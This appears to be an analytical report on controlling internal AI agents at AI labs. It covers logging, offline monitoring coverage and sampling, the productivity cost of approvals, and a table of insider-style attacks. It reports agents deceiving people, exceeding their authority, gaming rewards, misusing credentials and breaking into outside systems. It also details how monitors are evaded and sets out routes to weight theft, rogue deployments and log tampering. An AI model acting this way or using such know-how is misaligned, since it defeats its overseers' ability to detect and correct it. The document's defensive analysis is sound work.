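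People who administer the log should not also administer the agents. Someone with both jobs could give an agent access, let it act and then delete the evidence. A log administrator who runs no agents has less to hide, but their work should still be recorded in a log that someone else controls. If an agent helps maintain the log, the team whose agents are being logged should not control it.

A badly designed setting can accidentally undo this separation. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes a single setting at Anthropic that turned off both the blocking of biological-weapons content and the logging of alerts about it. It affected about 133 million exchanges on platforms where outside contractors rate models, and Anthropic took eleven months to find it. With separate settings for blocking and logging, alerts about unblocked exchanges would probably have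 exposed the problem much sooner.

Anthropic had at least kept the exchanges, so it could use a model to review them all afterward. The model flagged 1,197, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or safety tests. People read those 62 and found no clearly malicious use.

### From an entry to a decision

People will never read most log entries. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes how companies choose which ones people review. A system collects transcripts of agents' actions, and a monitor, usually another AI model, flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then judge the flagged activity and decide what to do. The monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted.

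In March 2026, IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the agents' tool use and reasoning. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of the session ending, assigned a category and a severity, and sent suspicious cases to people. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that the monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

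The 30 minutes begin when the session ends. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a ten-hour session, the review may come ten and a half hours later. OpenAI has since added faster monitoring to its research environment, and that monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes.

Anthropic monitors some traffic in full and samples the rest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives these shares:

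| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent software, when the model reasons at length | Output | All |
| Other long-reasoning output with signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

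A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to researchers. Help Net Security reports roughly 30 summaries a week, a figure apparently taken from older documents.

If a monitor samples each tool call independently with probability *s*, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* harmful calls is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

Sampling 25% of an agent's calls at random gives a 25% chance of including a single harmful call and a 94% chance of including at least one of ten. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the agent would have to make about 350 harmful calls before the chance of sampling one reached one half. Sampling can reveal repeated harmful calls, but a single theft will usually go undetected unless a monitor that reads all of the agent's output catches it.

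Anthropic aims to have central records by January 1, 2027, that would cover much more, including all its critical AI development. An investigator could use them to follow one agent across many systems. But whoever administers them would have power over the evidence of nearly everything the company does, which makes it more important to keep log administrators separate.

### Gaps in coverage and review

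OpenAI's 99.9% figure applies only to coding traffic. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's monitors did not run on the evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face. Carlucci and colleagues found that the unmonitored 0.1% is concentrated in custom or local setups, where an agent may also be missing other standard safeguards.

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, including agent activity that went unmonitored, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. In August, Anthropic said it had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. In its risk report that month, it acknowledged that coverage was still incomplete and that simple ways to disable the monitoring remained.

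Companies also have to update their monitors when they introduce a new model. Help Net Security points out that until they do, the monitor evaluates the new model using rules written for the old one.

Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are artificial transcripts of the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the whole process from the published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything employees had independently flagged, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

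The missing numbers matter because losses compound at each stage. If monitors cover 90% of harmful sessions, the pipeline sends 75% of those to a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see, the company acts on only 54% of harmful sessions. GovAI recommends that companies publish all three percentages and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble real ones. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published anything about their offline monitoring. Tech Policy Press reports that Google DeepMind has also released a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, but a roadmap doesn't show how well the monitoring works.

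Human reviewers can fail to act on a correct warning. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false alarms, which left flawed ones in use for longer. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar notes that OpenAI staff saw agents communicating without permission in late May, but nobody escalated its significance. Each serious flag should therefore have a named owner and a deadline, and anyone who dismisses it should have to write down why. A second reviewer could then use those reasons to check a sample of the dismissals.

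### Rebuilding an incident

Investigators from METR and Redwood had unusually rich records of the Hugging Face attack, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that their records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Container resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and others broke off early.

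The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within its limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated the timestamps and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. This would have been unnecessary if a scheduler had timestamped each entry when writing it.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The review took six days on site and used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free.

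A first search of audit logs can easily miss an incident, as happened at Anthropic. The company initially scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. That scan missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found in them a fourth break-in, from January.

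Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The stored transcripts allowed Anthropic to notify the fourth victim, but only about seven months after the break-in.

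### When a record comes too late

A log can deter an employee who knows it will record her name beside her agent's actions. It's much less clear that it deters the agent. A log limits the damage an agent does only if the company can detect the problem and respond before the harm is done. On July 19, for example, OpenAI's alert came in time, but its response came too late.

Even with an instant response, a 30-minute delay is too long for many actions:

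| Action | Time until the harm is hard to undo | Is review after 30 minutes soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights out at 10 gigabits per second | 7 to 27 minutes for a model with a trillion weights | No |
| Sending a secret or private file outside the company | Seconds | No |
| Deleting data that has no backup | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Switching off a monitor or widening an agent's own access | Seconds, since later actions may go unseen | No |
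| Using computing power without permission | The cost grows by the hour | Usually, if someone can stop the job |
| Merging faulty code | Until its release | Only if the release comes later |

Actions in the first four rows need a control that acts before they happen, such as an approval gate, a blocked connection or a classifier that can stop a command. *Safe AI Evaluation* likewise says that once a run meets a stopping condition, the controls must end the unsafe activity without waiting for the agent to respond.

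A company can choose how long merged code waits before release. Help Net Security notes that a monitor's risk score may arrive after someone has merged the change, so it often serves only as a warning. If the release system waits for the score, the same monitor can stop a faulty change from reaching production, but each release takes about half an hour longer.

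## What the controls cost in productivity

Half an hour lost per release is easy to measure, but controls on agents also reduce productivity in ways that are harder to see. For example, when an engineer gives up on a task because her agent couldn't get access, the lost work doesn't appear in any budget.

The controls reduce productivity in five ways. Agents and the people who depend on them wait for decisions. Approvers spend hours making those decisions. Some tasks go unfinished because the system denied the agent access it needed. Engineers have to build and maintain the gates, sandboxes and permission lists. Monitors use computing power that could have gone to research.

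### Estimating the cost of approvals

A simple formula covers the waiting and the approvers' hours:

*C* = *nt* + *nwb*,

where *n* is the number of requests a day, *t* the time an approver spends on each decision, *w* the average wait, and *b* the share of the agent's work that stops during the wait. The first term counts people's hours and the second counts agents' hours. A company should price them separately before adding them, because an idle agent uses little computing power and an approver draws a salary.

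About 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. If each needed an approver to make one two-minute decision a day, approvals would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 eight-hour working days. Since agents also work through the weekend, the company would need about 175 people on five-day weeks who did nothing else. Even then, approvers would see fewer than one in a thousand of the agents' decisions, because each agent made over 1,000 a day on average in August.

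Waiting time depends mostly on when approvers work. If they all worked the same eight-hour shift while requests arrived evenly around the clock, two-thirds of requests would arrive outside the shift and wait eight hours on average. Even if approvers cleared the backlog instantly each morning, the average wait across all requests would be 5.3 hours. If agents did nothing else in that time (*b* = 1), the company would lose 160,000 agent-hours a day, or 22% of its total. If they carried on with three-quarters of their work (*b* = 0.25), it would lose about 6%. Spreading the same approvers over three time zones would remove most of this loss without adding approver hours.

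The table shows how three common measures, applied one after another, reduce the approvers' hours:

| Measure | Decisions a day | Time for each | Approvers' time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every request | 30,000 | 2 minutes | 1,000 hours (125 working days) |
| The company pre-approves safe operations, which make up 84% of requests | 4,800 | 2 minutes | 160 hours (20 days) |
| A person sees only the riskiest eighth of the rest, and a model decides the others | 600 | 5 minutes | 50 hours (about 6 days) |
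| The person decides related requests in batches of five | 120 | 10 minutes | 20 hours (2.5 days) |

The 84% comes from Anthropic's experience with sandboxing, described below. The other figures are assumptions. Approvers get more time per request in the third row because the easy requests are gone.

Pre-approval accounts for 840 of the 980 hours saved, but it creates work for engineers, who have to establish that an operation is safe with any input an agent might give it and check again when the underlying system changes. Risk tiers let through risky requests that are misclassified as low-risk. Batching could help an approver notice small steps that add up, but it could also make one bad request harder to spot among four good ones. It also lengthens the wait, because the first request in a batch can't go ahead until the fifth arrives.

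Tight permissions slow work in ways that this formula leaves out. The most promising classifier in Noyan's tests denied a needed permission on about a fifth of tasks. At that rate, 30,000 tasks a day would produce about 6,000 stoppages, and handling them at five minutes each would take 500 hours of staff time a day.

### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. The sandbox lets Claude change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved servers. The user gets a prompt only when Claude tries to go beyond these limits. Anthropic argues that fewer prompts speed up work and reduce approval fatigue.

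The argument is sound. Answering a prompt requires a person to predict what a command will do, and a sandbox makes fewer of these predictions necessary by limiting what commands can do. But the 84% figure is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions it covers, over what period, or how it counted. The figure also counts prompts rather than time. The prompts that disappeared were probably the quick ones, so the time saved may be well below 84%.

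Engineers also have to set up the boundary and adjust it when a task requires access to something outside it. The saving will be smallest for agents that work on live infrastructure, since most of what they do lies outside any sandbox.

### Review at a firm that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements of a control under heavy load come from outside the AI companies. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and colleagues used records of 196,212 pull requests to study 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year.

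Developers started using AI tools in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. This staggered difference-in-differences design separates the effect of the tools from anything that affected everyone at once, such as the pressure of the target itself.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Excluding changes common to the whole firm, the estimated effect of AI use is a factor of about 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and two stricter methods gave weaker results.

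Across the firm, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. To keep commenting on 39%, reviewers would have had to comment on nearly twice as many pull requests as they did.

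At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure dropped in early 2026, but only because more changes skipped human review, so the firm's overall speed is a poor measure of how long review takes. For changes that received a written comment, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

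It isn't clear how much it lost by doing so. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though that measure misses faults nobody has noticed. The researchers also caution that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity. If some of the added code had little value, slowing it down would have done little harm.

The firm sells customer-support software, so its experience may not carry over to an AI company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has more relevant data, drawn from the public code of 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific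 contributors caused it.

Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference. Public code is also a weak guide to how companies handle their private code. But Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google take a similar view in *AI in SRE*, where they write that human code review can't grow in proportion to the volume of machine-produced code.

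### Outages that safer tools prevent

A control can also save time by preventing accidents. The best evidence comes from Google, though it predates AI agents and concerns human engineers. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a rule that every change to Google's live systems must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software or made through an audited emergency procedure.

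Under this rule, an engineer who wants to shut down a service sends the command to a safe proxy, a program that accepts only certain commands, instead of logging in to the service's machines. The proxy holds the command until a colleague approves it through a separate approval service. Other checks block the shutdown of a service that still has users and limit how many machines a change can reach at once, so a mistyped name affects a few machines or none.

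To estimate the benefit, Google's staff classified a sample of reports on past outages and extrapolated to the rest. They concluded that the system could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages within its scope, and that the savings were "significantly higher" than the cost of adopting it, but they gave no amounts. The estimate also depends on hindsight judgments by people who were promoting the system. Still, it is one of the few attempts to compare the benefit of such controls with their cost.

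Czapiński and Wolafka also calculated how risk grows with the number of people who have dangerous access. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has a 1.4% chance of at least one. For 1,400 engineers running a hundred services, the chance is 75%. With 30,000 agents, an outage would be practically certain. To hold the risk at 1.4%, each agent's chance of causing one would have to be below one in two million.

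This assumes that the mistakes are independent. Agents that share a model would tend to make mistakes at the same time, which would mean fewer bad days but more damage on each. That makes limits on how fast changes spread especially useful, and they take no approver's time.

If the approval service fails, nobody can make a routine change. Google therefore had to build an emergency procedure for each part of the system and assign staff to maintain it.

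### What AI companies say about their own costs

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

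OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after the September breach and resumed on October 1.

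The incident was not the only reason for this delay. OpenAI had also found that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, and it used part of the time to improve its alignment training. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The clearest figure is for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights, so the 20% doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's compute. On a fixed number of chips, this overhead reduces the monitored work that can be done by about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

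False alarms are a bigger burden than the computing the monitor needs. When it raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. One mistaken alert could halt a large training run. OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens.

During the security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers also left their usual work to help. Product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning. If the 150 engineers were away for two to three months, the effort took 25 to 38 years of engineering work, not counting the researchers' time or the effect of pausing features.

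In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. The freeze delayed work, but training a model on broken tasks would also waste time. In February, for example, the company had thrown away three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. After the July disclosures, it also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

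Only one of these projects set out to measure productivity. Anthropic says most of its work on the prototypes of isolated environments went into running real workloads in them to find out how much the environments would reduce productivity, but it has published no results. When Anthropic expressed its doubts about isolated networks in May, it also postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements.

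If the prototypes show that isolation slows research by 5%, a company would have difficulty explaining why it doesn't isolate its most sensitive models. If isolation slows research by half, few companies would adopt it unless their competitors did too. The prototypes leave out physical security of a matching standard, so they would understate the full slowdown.

### Whether a careful company falls behind

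The main objection to controls that slow development is that a company's rivals won't wait for it. If a developer delays its next model for a month to rebuild its sandboxes, a less careful rival may take its customers and best researchers, and with them its influence over how the industry handles safety. On this view, the delay makes AI more dangerous, because the frontier models then come from the less careful company.

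Anthropic has partly accepted this reasoning. It had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's August pause was a small test of the argument. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, it disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments. So OpenAI's closest rival did not simply press ahead. But both companies had just had incidents, so this is a poor guide to what a rival would do in a normal month.

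One reply to the objection is that incidents also cost time, and at moments the company doesn't choose. Measured in time alone, a control pays for itself when

Δ*p* × *L* > *d*,

where Δ*p* is how much the control lowers the chance of an incident in a year, *L* the days an incident would cost, and *d* the days of delay that the control causes in a year. If an incident costs two weeks and a control lowers its yearly chance by 50 percentage points, the control is worth up to seven days of delay, or about 2% of the year.

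That easily justifies removing a shared login or blocking outgoing traffic by default, but not a control that slows all research by 10%. The calculation changes if the incident is the theft of a model's weights, because the company could lose its whole lead. The calculation also includes only the company's own time. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in it did nothing to cause, and its losses don't appear in OpenAI's schedule. A company that considers only its own speed will therefore choose weaker controls than it should.

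Some controls also speed up work. Sandboxing lets an agent keep working without asking for permission, and an agent confined to a test cluster can try things that nobody would allow on a live one. This argument is convincing for sandboxes and pre-approved tools, which replace a person's decision with a fixed limit. It doesn't apply to multi-party authorization for model weights, which protects them by adding a delay and requiring a second person.

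The objection is also weaker when the same controls slow rivals too. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which puts safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, and pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. It says the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible. A shared rule would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of a control that slows work, but only if outsiders could check that everyone followed it. Controls that barely slow work don't need such a rule, and a company can't reasonably cite competition as its reason for lacking them.

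No public study appears to measure the full effect of these controls on productivity inside an AI company, so it is mostly guesswork how many of them have little effect. The companies already have much of the data. Approval gates record when each request arrived and when someone decided it, and policy engines record what they blocked. To measure the effect on output, a company could introduce a new control one team at a time and compare the change in each team's output with that of teams still waiting for the control, as Hao He and colleagues did with AI tools. It should also count the tasks that engineers stop giving to agents, because approval gates don't record them.

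## Which insider-style attacks the controls block

A control that slows research is easier to justify if it stops an attack that would otherwise succeed. An insider-style attack uses access the company granted. The attacker may be a misaligned agent, an agent following injected text, or a disloyal employee using an agent. All of them need much the same access to do the same damage, so a company can judge its controls against each attack without knowing who would carry it out.

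### Stealing weights and running unauthorized copies

To steal weights, an agent has to read them, or change a program that can read them, and then get them out of the company's network. Most internal agents need only a model's answers, so least privilege can deny them any access to the weights. For the few agents that handle weights, the company relies on a person to approve the exact program and on limits on outgoing data.

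Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists ten notable controls on model weights. Several of them, such as hardware login keys, approved laptops and a rule that rejects requests from outside approved network locations, work best against outsiders, because an internal agent may already be working on an approved machine in a session that an employee has logged in to. The speed limits, the requirement for a second employee's approval and the ban on storing weights outside the company's perimeter still apply to such an agent.

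Anthropic considers its weight security only a weak reason to expect that Opus 4.6 would not escape with its own weights. It relies more on the model being disinclined to try, on monitoring, and on its belief that an escaped copy could do limited harm. It also argues that catching the model in an attempt might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it.

A copy can also do harm without leaving the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Starting one requires permission to launch jobs and access to either the weights or a service that runs the model. Few agents need both, and an approval gate should make any large launch wait for sign-off. A small job among thousands of legitimate ones is harder to spot. Anthropic thinks staff might notice because AI chips are scarce,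 but it considers this a weak safeguard too.

Detection helps more here than it does with theft. An unauthorized copy has to keep running to be useful, so the company can still shut it down a week later.

### Tampering with code, data and research

Planting a flaw in code requires only the right to propose changes, which every coding agent has. Least privilege can limit which files the agent can change, and separation of duties gives other people and programs a chance to catch the flaw before release.

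Anthropic runs automatic tests of properties that should always hold. For example, if two machines should never be able to exchange network traffic, a test checks that they can't. Such a test works whether a change that breaks the property was careless or malicious, and however convincingly its author explains it, but somebody has to think of the property in advance.

An agent that writes training data could try to influence the next model. Anthropic thinks this would take far more data than one session produces, so the agent would have to misbehave repeatedly. The company runs automatic filters over much but not all of its training data, and staff spot-check the data by hand. A record of which agent wrote each example would let the company remove everything a suspect agent wrote, but any model already trained on those examples would need retraining.

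Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. The simulations show that models can tamper in this way, but not how often internal agents would try to.

Mislabeled transcripts could also weaken safety research, for instance by making a monitor look more accurate than it is. An agent that wanted to mislead researchers could tamper with a few important experiments or do slightly poor work everywhere. Anthropic considers monitoring moderately useful against targeted tampering, because researchers usually watch the model's commands during its most important work and could undo most of the harm if they caught it quickly. Monitoring is less useful when the agent suggests hypotheses or interprets results, since it can mislead researchers without running a suspicious command.

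### Tampering with the checks and with people

To alter a log or monitor, an agent needs write access to the records, the monitor's settings or the software that sends it data. Very few tasks require such access, so the company can withhold it from nearly all agents. If an agent does have it, the monitor may be easy to defeat. METR reports that its researcher at Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could read the researcher's planning would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

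An agent may be able to gain an employee's cooperation just by talking to them, for example by asking for a login or offering a harmless explanation for suspicious code. It could also use a credential it finds. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways its user had not intended. Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with such a login, and requiring a second approver means persuading one person isn't enough.

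An agent can also help a disloyal employee. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, agents helped users commit fraud. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to refuse such an employee, and the second person's approval matters even when the agent has behaved well in tests.

### What each control does against each attack

The ratings in the table are judgments rather than measurements, and they assume that every control works as designed and that the attacker has an ordinary engineering agent's access. "Blocks" means the control stops the attack even if nobody notices it. "Slows" means the attack needs more time, more steps or another person's mistake.

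| Attack | Least privilege | Isolation | Divided duties | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | Blocks: most agents need only a model's answers | Slows: speed limits stretch the transfer over days | Slows: whoever writes the program can't launch it alone | Slows: the thief needs a plausible reason for access | Detects later: nobody can recall the copy |
| Running unauthorized copies | Blocks: few agents need both launch rights and the model | Slows: the copy can reach few other systems | Slows: whoever prepares a job can't authorize it | Slows: large jobs need approval, but small ones may not | Detects later: the cluster's records show chips in use |
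| Planting a flaw in code, data or training | Slows: the agent can change fewer files | Little effect: the flaw leaves through the normal release | Slows: others review, test and build the change | Slows: a careful reader may catch it | Detects later: the log identifies the author once someone finds the flaw |
| Weakening safety research or evaluations | Slows: the agent can't edit pass marks or past scores | Little effect: the poor work happens inside the sandbox | Slows: someone else can repeat an important result | Little effect: each piece of work looks acceptable | Detects later: raw results can expose faked data, but not low effort |
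| Altering logs or monitors | Blocks: very few tasks need write access | Blocks: records go to a machine agents can't enter | Slows: the attacker needs help from an administrator | Slows: someone outside the team must agree | Detects later: a hash stored elsewhere exposes rewritten entries |
| Gaining credentials or cooperation | Slows: a borrowed login opens less | Little effect: agents have to talk to people | Slows: one person's help isn't enough | Slows: the attacker must also deceive the approver | Detects later: the log may name the wrong person |

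Only least privilege and isolation block any of the attacks. No control blocks an agent from planting flaws, weakening research or deceiving people, because the agent does these things with access that its job requires.

A company that can remove only some permissions should start with those an agent needs for theft, unauthorized copying or tampering with logs. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests setting such priorities empirically, by working backward from existing benchmarks for a particular use of AI. The paper covers defense and intelligence, but an AI company could try the same with benchmarks for research engineering.

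### Two human insiders

Both of the following cases involve people who already had access, so they offer a rough check on the table.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern it had dismissed in August had maliciously interfered with model training on a research project. It said that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected, and that rumors of more than 8,000 disrupted chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses were seriously exaggerated. It later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

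If ByteDance described the damage accurately, it stayed within one project, which is what least privilege should achieve. Within that project, an intern's access was enough to disrupt other people's work until someone noticed. This matches the table, although ByteDance had an obvious interest in playing down the harm.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI datacenters to a personal account. According to his first indictment, from March 2024, he began in May 2022 and uploaded more than 500 files over about a year, while secretly working with technology companies in China. Google found these uploads only when it searched its records after noticing another one in December 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

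Ding had some legitimate reason to use this kind of material, so narrower permissions might have reduced the theft without preventing it. Controls on outgoing data failed to stop him. The logs were good enough to reconstruct what he had taken, but Google searched them about 19 months after the first upload. An agent copying weights would have finished long before then. The indictment also says that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so the badge records correctly logged a scan but made him appear to be at work in the United States.

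These cases probably make detection look better than it is, since nobody can write about insiders that companies never caught. Both companies could also take the insiders to court, but an agent faces no legal penalty.

### How much the risk reports rest on controls

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

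The evidence on ability came from benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and information from the companies about how they use agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish or appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

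This conclusion rests more on the agents' weaknesses than on the companies' controls. METR found that monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. It thought monitoring was likely to work mainly because the most advanced models have to reason through hard problems in ordinary language, which a monitor can read. A different model design could remove that need.

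METR's reassurance also applies only once a company is actively investigating. In July, OpenAI's agents were active on the internet for days before the company understood what they were doing. They were part of a test OpenAI had started, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but the delay shows how important it is to start an investigation.

Anthropic described the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible". It examined eight pathways and rated how much each safeguard contributes to its confidence. These are its ratings for the six pathways inside Anthropic:

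| Pathway | Model's lack of inclination | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread poor work on safety research | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Flaws in code that help later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned data for later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Escape with model weights | Moderate | Moderate |
| A lasting unauthorized copy inside the company | Moderate | Weak |

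The other two pathways are sabotage at other AI developers, rated moderate for both the model's lack of inclination and monitoring, and distorted decisions in governments, rated strong for lack of inclination and weak for monitoring. Monitoring is never rated strong, and no pathway relies on it more than on lack of inclination. Anthropic calls its safeguards against sabotage "relatively modest" but argues that they are enough because the model probably isn't trying to cause harm and isn't skilled enough to do so subtly.

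The evidence for good alignment includes simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, and experience with earlier models trained in similar ways. Anthropic's argument about controls is that most routes to catastrophe require either frequent harmful actions or a few very complex ones, that the model would probably make visible mistakes along the way, and that even a handful of clear detections could lead the company to restrict or modify it. A monitor can therefore miss most attempts and still prevent the worst outcome. This argument is weakest for attacks that need to succeed only once, as Anthropic acknowledges in the case of unauthorized copies.

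Tests of the monitor were limited. The monitor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic attack sessions and all five real sessions that staff had edited to include an attack. Detecting five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate of about half. Anthropic did not test the whole process from the agent's action to the human response. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April and corrected the text three days later to say that adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system.

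The February report also lists events that would undermine its argument, so the company can recognize when to stop relying on an old conclusion. They include a model of similar ability copying out weights or comparably protected data, a critical safety function in which no expert routinely checks the model's work in depth, and use of a model in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does.

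By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its new Risk Report covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It broke the risk down as

expected harm = *P* × *H* × *u*,

where *P* is the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, *H* the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and *u* the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Anthropic applied this to misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones.

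Controls act mainly on *u*. For unknown misalignment across many situations, Anthropic claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If, for illustration, *P* is 1% and *u* is 40%, expected harm is 0.4% of *H*. The evidence on alignment has reduced expected harm by a factor of 100, and the controls have reduced it by a further factor of 2.5.

Anthropic's central claim in the August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is probably true for now but points out that, by the report's own account, many of its other claims fail if this one is false. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice the warning signs, since it found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

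Two of his other objections directly concern controls. The harmful behavior might resemble the minor misbehavior that companies already tolerate, so a monitor could flag it without anyone realizing it was important. Showing that a company has an answer to eight pathways it chose itself is also weak evidence that it could handle a ninth. He is also not convinced that the harm would be limited if a model as capable as Model 2 escaped. The report gives him some further reason for concern, since it discloses a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

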